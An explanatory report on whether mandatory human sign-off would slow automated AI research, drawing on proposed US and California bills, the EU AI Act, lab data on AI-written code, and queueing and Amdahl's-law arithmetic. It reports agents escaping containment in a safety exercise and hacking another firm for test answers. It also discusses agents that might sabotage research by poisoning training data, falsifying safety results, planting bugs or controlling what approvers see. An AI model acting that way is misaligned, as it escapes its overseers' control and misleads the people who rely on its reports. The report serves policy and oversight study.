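# Would mandated human sign-off slow automated AI research?

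## What would a human sign-off rule for AI research require?

A human sign-off rule for AI research would forbid certain steps in building an AI system until a named person had recorded their approval. Such rules have become a political issue because AI systems now do much of the work of building new AI systems. This work, called automated AI research, includes writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. If it goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and each successor is better at building the next. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in November that AI companies seemed to be getting very close to recursive self-improvement and, by some estimates, could reach it by the summer of 2027.

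Whether sign-off would slow any of this depends on which steps need approval and on what the approver has to do before giving it.

### One research cycle

Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes on long programming tasks. The cycle starts when an AI agent, a model that can use software tools as well as answer questions, reviews records of the current model's failures and proposes a fix. The fix is a new set of practice problems, with a program that grades the answers automatically. A rule could require the first approval here, so that a person decides which ideas the agents may pursue.

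The agent next writes the code for the problem generator and the grader and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the company's shared code that others can review before anyone merges it. Software teams have long asked for a colleague's approval at this stage, so a sign-off rule would make an existing practice mandatory. Pull requests are also so frequent that a rule covering all of them could require thousands of sign-offs a week at a large company.

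The agent then tests the new practice problems by training one small model with them and another without them, and comparing the two. A test like this may take a few hours on a modest number of chips, and agents can run many at once. It would be impractical for people to read the plan for each test, but a rule could require a signature for a whole batch, or for any experiment above a set amount of computing power.

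If the change works, the company combines it with others and trains the full-size model, which can take weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. The start of a large training run is the obvious place for sign-off because there are only a few such runs a year, each is expensive, and senior people already decide on them. But many faults get in earlier, through the code and the practice problems, and the person signing off will find them only by checking that earlier work.

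After training, the company uses the model internally to find failures and propose fixes for the next model. A person who withholds approval for internal use can therefore keep a model that has already been trained from speeding up the next round of development. A rule that applies only to customer release would not affect this cycle, because release comes last, and by then the model may have been used for months to help build its successor.

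### Delay and screening

A sign-off rule can have two separate effects, delay and screening. The delay effect is the time the rule adds to research, whatever the quality of the review. The screening effect is the share of bad steps that the rule stops or changes. A bad step is one that should not go ahead as proposed, such as a training run that would teach the model to cheat its grader.

Human sign-off can delay research, screen out problems, do both, or do neither. A committee that meets every Friday and approves every request unread causes delay without screening. A request that arrives on Monday waits four days, and every bad request goes through. Review can also screen without causing delay. If the chips for a training run are busy with another job for two more weeks, a reviewer can spend three days of that time on the plan, find that test questions have leaked into the training data,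 and have them removed. If the chips were idle during her review, it would also delay the run. An engineer who rubber-stamps requests, approving each one within seconds without examining it, neither delays nor screens the research, though the company still ends up with a complete set of signatures.

Supporters of sign-off want different things from it. Those who want more time for safety research could accept the Friday committee, but anyone who fears a sabotaged model would find it useless.

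### Where the demand came from

The best-known version of such a rule dates from 2024, when scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposed a red line that would bar any AI from improving itself or another AI without "explicit human approval and assistance". They included winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Requiring assistance as well as approval means that people must do part of the work, so the research could not run entirely at machine speed even if they approved every step.

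A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote of the red line, in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policy. They ask that, by the time AI agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering, developers "thoroughly understand the safety-critical details" of how their systems are trained and tested, but they provide no checklist for approvers. By their test, a lab reaches that level of automation when going without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

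Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the details of the training process, the design of safeguards and the experiments that assess risk, not just know the facts about them. They also say that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. They worry that an agent with its own goals could sabotage the work by planting dangerous knowledge in the synthetic data it writes for training, falsifying the results of a safety experiment, or slipping bugs into code. An approver who read only the agent's own summary would probably miss all of this.

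Sign-off also depends on another of Clymer and colleagues' recommendations, which concerns tools for detecting agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. Without such tools, a company cannot tell whether people signed off on every step. A working rule therefore has to say which steps count, who may sign, and what that person must have examined, and it needs a way to catch steps that bypassed sign-off. Checking whether a signatory understood the training run is much harder than counting signatures, and Clymer and colleagues do not say how a regulator would do it. They did not intend their paper as a rulebook, and they describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

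### What the bills would require

Politicians took up the subject in the summer of 2026. CNN's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (Isidore, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned that AI might soon develop itself without human involvement and that the industry needed a "brake pedal". Then more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the firm Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By late September heads of state had issued a joint call for control of the most advanced models. In response, Brakel (2026), in the Future of Life Institute statement *We must pressure AI companies*, urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe.

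The table sorts the main American proposals by whose decision they would require, based on descriptions from sponsors and the press.

| Proposal | Approval by a person inside the lab | Approval by a government | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | No | Yes, for training and for deployment | Yes, on self-improving models, until safeguards exist and an agency approves |
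| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | No | Yes, before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Possibly, if the regulator demands it | Power to block a model | Only if the regulator uses its powers that way |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | No | No | Yes, permanent for superintelligence, with a pause on other advanced development |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Becker, California) | No | State limits on computing power and timing | No |

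The SAFE AI Act is the closest proposal to a sign-off rule. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could presumably also accept a signature as enough, since the quoted words leave it to decide what counts as "meaningful". Clymer and colleagues found the same gap in the red line. The draft does require government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment, and so before a model could start helping to build its successor. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

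Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a company needs approval to release an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. As described, the bill would let a company repeat the whole research cycle several times in-house before it needed approval. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also give the government power to block dangerous models, and it lists recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

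Government approval has the same weakness as approval by an employee, because somebody still has to do the reading. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal testing, warns that such a requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release.

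*Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's bill, based on a summary he gave CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that act alone to change their basic goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. The ban would hold until the federal government had guardrails in place and an agency approved the activity, and would then become a system of government approval. Independent auditors would work inside every leading lab and report to that agency, and employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties.

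A ban of this kind would still have to define what counts as human approval. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended in November that the state have power to cap recursive self-improvement, which Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes as a model designing its successor "without human input". If one click counts as human input, a company can fall outside that definition by adding a click. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, treats how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement as an open question, and any law that bans or caps the practice will need an answer.

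The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar avoids some of this by banning a kind of system rather than a way of working. The two announced it on September 3, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported its unveiling on September 23. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence, even if a lab or regulator signed off on it. It would also ban AI that could overthrow governments or, according to Common Dreams, subvert commands to shut down. MeriTalk adds that other advanced development would pause until Congress had set federal safety rules.

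Two other bills in Congress deal with self-improving or dangerous AI, but neither would require prior approval. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Politico covered in July in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it judged too dangerous. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track AI's progress in improving itself, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

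The newest proposals come from California, where the legislature opened its session on December 7. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker's bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs may devote to recursive self-improvement, and would make them wait before using a new model to train others. A day later, the same outlet's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reported instead that the state's emergency services office could impose such limits only after certain official findings. Under either account, the bill would slow research directly rather than through a human reviewer. State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a temporary pause on recursive self-improvement and, in a separate measure, continuous human oversight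 of AI development by evaluators from outside the labs. That oversight measure is the only state proposal here that would make human involvement routine.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

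Article 14 requires very little sign-off. An overseer must be able to intervene, but the system does not have to wait for permission. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where in most cases nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Article 14 also does not apply to research inside an AI lab, because building AI is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service, as well as systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. A lab might not qualify for these exemptions, since a commercial model that also writes training code does not have research as its sole purpose, and using it in-house may count as putting it into service.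 Even then, Article 14 would not apply, because the work would still not be on the high-risk list. The Act separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but these duties do not include having a named person approve any particular step.

### Bottleneck or formality

Some people expect that humans would become the bottleneck under a sign-off rule. Agents work through the night and can write a change faster than anyone can read it. Each approval would add human time to a process that otherwise runs at machine speed, and as agents got faster, waiting for approval would take up a larger share of each cycle. Anthropic has already described human review as a bottleneck in its own work. People who favour pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, see this delay as a benefit, but a company with rivals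 in countries that have no such rule will see it as a disadvantage.

Others expect reviewers to approve everything without properly checking it. Most of what agents submit is fine, and a reviewer who has approved two hundred sound requests has little reason to suspect the next one. She has more requests than she has time to check, she needs an AI system to explain many of them, and her employer wants to beat its competitors. She also has to justify refusals but not approvals. Clymer and colleagues warn that competition may drive companies to delegate most software research to agents, and that effective human oversight may shrink as they do. If so, sign-off would add a few seconds to each step and stop nothing. It could even do harm by giving regulators a record of checks that nobody made.

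Both predictions can be true of the same rule, although they nearly contradict each other for a request that is handled immediately. The Friday committee, for example, delays every request until it meets and then approves it with little scrutiny.

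## How much of AI research do people still approve today?

A sign-off rule would not slow research if it only required approvals that AI labs already give. It would matter more for steps that nobody approves now, or that somebody approves without checking the work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on their use of AI in research, but most count what AI systems produce, and only a few show what people do with the results.

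### How much AI systems write

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, when the company first released its coding agent, Claude Code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it counts lines that reach production and that it can attribute to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other automatic tools generated. By September, Claude's share of code contributions had passed 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), which drew on the company's securities filing.

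Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers still had to approve that code, EconoTimes reported in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). A rule requiring an engineer to approve AI-written code would therefore not have changed Google's practice in April.

Approval means little unless somebody reads the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The filing gives a multiple of more than 45 for the third quarter, though it may not count code in quite the same way. Suppose Anthropic's engineers read every line their colleagues proposed in 2024. To do the same at the third-quarter volume, each would have to read 45 times as much per day. An engineer who tripled her reading would get through one line in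 fifteen.

Research has sped up much less than code production. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI, though the company expects the true gain was lower. Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. By August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

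Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, which the engineer overseeing the work thought would have taken a person four years. If each fix had needed its own sign-off, people would have had to give more than 800 approvals for one maintenance job. Under a rule that covered all code changes, reviewers would spend much of their time on work like this, which has little to do with recursive self-improvement.

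### How often people step in

Google has published the most direct count of human involvement, in which about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). Google's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It described people as still involved, though AI was taking over some components.

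People may have approved some of the other 12% too, since an engineer can approve a change that she did nothing to steer. They also may not have read the 88% closely. An engineer who tells an agent halfway through a job to try another approach would presumably count as steering it, but she might never look at the finished code. The figure therefore shows that people are involved in most of the work, but not how much of it they review and approve, which we would need to know to judge the effect of a sign-off rule.

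OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the share of tasks that agents finish alone. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company reported in November that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of models after training. The 46% figure does not measure approval either, because an agent that needs no help for three hours may still hand its results to a person who checks them.

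Anthropic has a similar measure for Claude Code. Another copy of Claude counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. Anthropic reads the trend as evidence that Claude's code works. This is probably the main explanation, but users who check less will also correct less. If an engineer accepted a flawed result, the session could still count as a success unless the judge noticed the flaw.

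The amount of unsupervised work per person is also growing. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this figure counts the agents' running time in eight-hour units, not discoveries or successful experiments, so it is a poor measure of progress but a fair measure of how much there is to supervise. A researcher who wanted to follow everything her agents did would have, on average, three workdays of their activity to review each day, on top of her own work.

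### What people still decide

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people at the company set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models in response to an earlier incident. Because people there already make these decisions, a law requiring sign-off on large training runs would probably cause OpenAI little delay, though it could change what the approver has to examine before signing off.

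People have handed over more of the lower-level decisions, such as how to design experiments. In April Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The score measured progress across the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, although the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Requiring sign-off on the problem and the rubric would have added no delay, since people had decided both anyway, but requiring it for each experiment would have stopped the agents repeatedly.

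Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. Its agents now control part of the computing budget for the next Gemini model and decide which experiments to run with it, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. The lab has not disclosed how much of the budget they control. Approving such a budget in effect approves a whole series of experiments at once, most of which people may not have considered in advance. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, described the arrangement in November and said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. But according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), he also called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Google's October finding of no significant speed-up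 may therefore already be out of date.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Under the post's definition of "led", a person still supervises the work and approves the outputs. A rule that required only a person's approval would therefore change little, even in the most automated quarter of Anthropic's research.

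However, the definition does not require the person to understand what she approves. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the safety-critical details thoroughly, so they would not accept approval without that understanding. The same 26% could count as work that already complies or work that needs much more human time, depending on which standard a legislature chose.

In the spring of 2026, a good researcher's judgement still sometimes improved on the agent's, but neither she nor her manager could know beforehand when it would. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed models only what came before, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's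 next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

### Automated review and management by exception

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can be merged. People still review code, and Anthropic treats the resulting bottleneck as an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. But people may feel less need to review a change carefully once the automated reviewer has passed it.

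To test the reviewer, Anthropic ran a retrospective analysis of past incidents on claude.ai, its consumer service. Automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached customers. This is a real gain, because by definition these were bugs that the existing process had let through. It is also a narrow result:

- The test used only bugs that had caused incidents, so it cannot show how many of the faults that people normally catch the automated reviewer would miss.
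- Anthropic credits the faulty code to its engineers. A Claude reviewer might do worse on code by Claude, if the two share blind spots.
- The bugs were accidents in a consumer product. An agent trying to sabotage a training run would choose a flaw that its reviewer was unlikely to notice.

Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raised. If it also flagged half of all good changes, engineers would soon ignore it.

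In *Steps of AI Adoption*, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, describes how people can manage by exception once they stop following each task. They review only the cases the system flags. Suppose nine of a thousand changes are bad and the automated reviewer flags three of those nine. If the manager rejects all three, her record looks perfect even though she never saw the other six.

A sign-off rule would fit badly with this way of working, since most steps would have no named approver. The lab would have to either bring people back into the routine cases, which could take a lot of time, or have somebody sign once for everything the system did not flag. If legislators allowed the second option, they would in effect be allowing management by exception.

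One Anthropic employee working at this distance had not written any code for about five months, though they may still have been reading it. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That employee would have been poorly placed to sign off on research on such a day. Anthropic selected these accounts from internal discussions in or before May 2026, so we can't tell from them how common the experience is.

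### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The paper distinguishes both from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff time and tools that a company could use for oversight. A company with plenty of capacity can still have a wide gap if it decides that checking costs too much, or neglects it.

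Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Agents that write code and run experiments free researchers to check results, and their logs make their work easier to audit than a human colleague's. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. But agents produce more code and more decisions to review, and if progress speeds up, each decision carries higher stakes. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Chan and colleagues add that a lab may use the time it saves to make models more capable, which would again increase the need for oversight.

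Some work can go unread without causing much trouble. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes observers who liken AI research tools to modern programming languages, which spared people from writing machine code. Hardly anyone reads the machine code that a compiler produces, and this causes little trouble because compilers seldom make mistakes. If agents became as dependable as compilers, requiring people to read their output would cause delay and catch almost no errors. Agents that fail three-quarters of one class of coding task are far less dependable than that. They may also have goals that lead them to hide a fault, which compilers do not.

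Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Five of them would help most in judging a sign-off rule.

| Metric | What the lab would record | Use in judging a sign-off rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI permission lists | Which actions agents may take, and what human approval each one needs, if any | Shows which approvals would be new |
| Researcher time allocation | How researchers divide their hours, from time-tracking software | Shows how much time people spend on oversight |
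| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff surveys on AI's part in research priorities, training runs and deployment | Shows how far approvers depend on AI advice |
| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-written outputs with defects, by level of oversight | Helps to estimate the screening effect for ordinary faults |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that the lab's checks catch | Helps to estimate the screening effect for sabotage |

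The permission list would be the best evidence of how much a rule would change. Suppose a lab's list lets agents merge experimental code without review but requires a director's approval for any training run above a set size. A law requiring sign-off on large runs would then change nothing at that lab, while a law covering all code would change its practice greatly. Chan and colleagues consider permission lists, time tracking and the surveys among the most feasible places for companies to start. OpenAI has begun on time tracking, and its November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), has a section on where researchers allocate their time.

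Retrospectives take the most effort because the lab has to label each output with the amount of review it received, then count the defects later. They can also mislead if engineers send the riskiest changes for the fullest review, because the reviewed code may then have more defects than the unread code even though the review caught some. A lab could prevent this by choosing some changes at random for closer reading. Red-teaming avoids the problem because the testers know where the sabotage is, but they have to instruct the model to attempt it, in a sandbox that may not resemble the lab's real systems.

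### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the labs can yet see how long approvals take or how often reviewers refuse them. Reviewers at one lab might spend twenty seconds on each change and refuse nothing, while reviewers at another might spend an hour and send back one change in five. Sign-off would be a formality at the first lab, but at the second it would probably slow the work and may well improve it. Both labs could truthfully report that a person approves all AI-written code, and both would already comply with a law that required human approval.

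Even Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics would not fill this gap completely, because none of them is a refusal rate or a waiting time. Time tracking would show that an engineer spent two hours reviewing a request on Tuesday, but not that the request had been in her queue since the previous Thursday.

AI labs could easily find out how much of their research people still approve, since ordinary software tools record when somebody opens, comments on or merges a pull request. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million such events from 718 firms to study what happens when companies adopt AI coding tools. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision, so reviewers there were evidently not approving everything at a glance. AI labs may be different, with more capable agents and a stronger reason to hurry, and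 finding out would require the labs' own records.

Even when a company gives an outside evaluator access, the public may not learn the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, reports a study for which Anthropic granted a high level of access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot judge for themselves how firmly it supported the conclusions.

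Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting instead, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. For this they favour the surveys of high-stakes decisions, counts of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, and figures on computing power and spending. They don't include permission lists, although a government drafting a sign-off rule would probably want those lists first.

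## When does an approval step set the pace of research?

We can work out how much a review of a given length would slow research, even without the labs' own records. The slowdown depends mostly on how long the approver actually takes and whether any useful work can be done while she decides.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research cycle takes 20 days, with 18 days of work and two of review. AI then makes the work 20 times faster, so it takes 0.9 days. In a lab where review still takes two days, the cycle now takes 2.9 days, which is about seven times as fast as before. In a lab where the reviewer approves after ten minutes, it takes just over 0.9 days, which is about 22 times as fast. The second lab moves about three times as fast as the first, even though both require human approval in every cycle.

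The general rule comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, argued against building machines out of many linked processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third, so extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times faster. His paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the usual formula:

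speedup = 1 / (s + p / N)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on steps that do not get faster, p is the rest, and N is how many times faster the rest becomes. In the example, s is 0.1, p is 0.9 and N is 20, which gives a speedup of 6.9. The speedup cannot exceed 1/s, or ten, however large N becomes, because the two days of review would remain even if the work took no time.

Once AI has sped up the work, shortening the review becomes the best way to go faster. Making the AI twice as fast again would cut the cycle from 2.9 days to 2.45, while halving the review would cut it to 1.9. Replacing the two-day review with a ten-minute one would have saved a tenth of the cycle before AI, but would now save more than two-thirds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the same point about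 automation in general. It argues that each further step a company hands to AI speeds it up more than the last, so the company gives up more and more speed by keeping people involved. A sign-off rule would therefore meet the most resistance when research was moving fastest.

### Anthropic's review bottleneck

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" as the company pushed more code around the organisation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* called review "the constraint". Anthropic made a narrower claim, that review would become the bottleneck to AI development as a whole if people could not keep up with Claude. It also named other limits. Staff working with Claude had come up with far more ideas than the company could pursue, and experiments still needed computing power even when they took almost no human time.

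The bottleneck does not seem to have limited code production for long. Code merged per engineer appears to have grown more than fivefold between the second and third quarters. Engineers can't have spent five times as many hours on review unless they had been spending very few before, so each line probably got less human attention. If so, the company relieved the bottleneck by reviewing less closely, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

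Amdahl's law also helps to explain why Anthropic's research sped up so much less than its coding. In August the company judged that its research was not yet twice as fast. If writing code had become 45 times faster and nothing else had changed, at least about half of the original research time would have gone on things other than writing code. Counting lines of code exaggerates the gain, but even if coding were only four times faster, that share would still be at least about a third. Some of that time goes on review, and some on waiting for experiments to finish, which a sign-off rule would not affect.

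### How many reviewers a rule would need

The number of reviewers that a rule requires follows from the volume of work:

reviewers needed = items per day × minutes per item / 480

The 480 is the number of minutes in an eight-hour day. To review 10,000 items a day at 30 minutes each, a lab would need 625 full-time reviewers. At one minute each, it would need 21. Ten thousand items a day is not an extreme figure. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, so 10,000 items would be one a day for every three agents.

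A lab with only 21 reviewers could comply with the rule without slowing down if each review took one minute, but a person can check little in that time. A legislature that wanted 30-minute reviews would have to require that length or require labs to employ enough reviewers for it.

Current monitoring is far from sign-off, as the same formula shows. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people look at about 50 of them. If a person had to spend ten minutes deciding on each flag, the work would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, people would need nearly two years to clear them, although a company could presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

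Better agents might reduce the human work per item without reducing the total. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a task as a series of decisions and assumes that a person must inspect a fixed fraction of them. In Liang's simulations, a more accurate agent that corrected most of its own mistakes cut human effort per decision by more than half, but doubling the number of decisions still doubled total human effort. Liang concedes that this scaling follows largely from the assumptions, and that it does not hold where a computer can check the output, as with a mathematical proof.

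Liang's treatment of reliability suggests another way to keep human review from slowing research. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the lab wants at least an 80% chance of no errors between one check and the next. A person has to check every 22 steps. If the agent gets 99.9% of steps right, a person has to check only every 223. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do about ten times the work with the same number of checks, so human review need not hold research back if reliability improves as fast as output grows. But the lab has to know the error rate before it can safely space out the checks, and an agent that is hiding sabotage has no steady error rate to measure.

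### Reading everything

No realistic number of reviewers could read everything that a large group of agents writes. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated that 10,000 AI agents doing research would produce about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full-time would get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read.

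The calculation is correct, given its inputs. Ten thousand agents each writing 1,000 tokens a second produce 864 billion tokens a day. A thousand people each reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through 600 million words a week, or an average of about 86 million a day. The agents therefore write just over 10,000 times as much as the people can read, or perhaps 7,500 times as much if we allow for tokens being shorter than words.

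Lermen's figure for how fast agents write looks too high, though. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues report that the agents generated 130 billion tokens, which comes to about 41 tokens a second per agent, a twenty-fourth of Lermen's figure. Agents presumably spend some time waiting for tools and for each other. At 41 tokens a second, 10,000 agents would write about 400 times as much as 1,000 people could read.

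This correction makes little practical difference. At a ratio of 400, the thousand readers would still need about four years to get through those 88 hours of work. Lermen also expects the gap to widen about a hundredfold in four years, because the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that the volume of AI research may overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand.

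A sign-off rule could cover only part of this text. Nobody had to read the 130 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes result, because a computer could check the finished proof. Much of what agents write is reasoning that leads nowhere or drafts that they replace. An approver could read just the final proposal and the main results, perhaps a few thousand words. But somebody has to select that material, and if the agents do it, the approver sees only what they chose to show her.

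### Queues and office hours

A request usually spends more time waiting for a reviewer than being read. For a single reviewer who takes requests in order, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

average time to a decision = review time / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of her working time that reviews take up. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. For reviews that take 30 minutes on average, it gives these results:

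| Utilisation | Average time to a decision, in working hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 95% | 10 |
| 99% | 50 |

A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time handles about 14 requests a day, and at 99% she handles about 16. Those two extra requests raise the average time to a decision from five hours to more than six working days. If requests arrive faster than she can review them, the queue keeps growing for as long as that continues. The 625 reviewers in the earlier calculation would be busy 100% of the time, so a lab would need somewhat more than 625.

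A two-day review may therefore consist mostly of waiting. If the reviewer is busy 97% of the time, a 30-minute review takes about two working days to come back. A second reviewer who took half the requests would cut this to about an hour. If the first reviewer instead read less carefully and spent 15 minutes on each request, she would be busy only half the time, and decisions would come back in 29 minutes on average. Few managers could resist cutting a delay from two days to half an hour without adding staff, and approval records would not show that the reviews had become less careful.

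Requests wait less when a large team reviews them, because each request can go to whoever is free. By the standard formula for a shared queue, 650 interchangeable reviewers could handle those 10,000 half-hour reviews a day with an average wait of under a minute. Requiring sign-off from a named person who understands the particular training run would reduce this advantage, because few people would qualify and each would have a separate queue.

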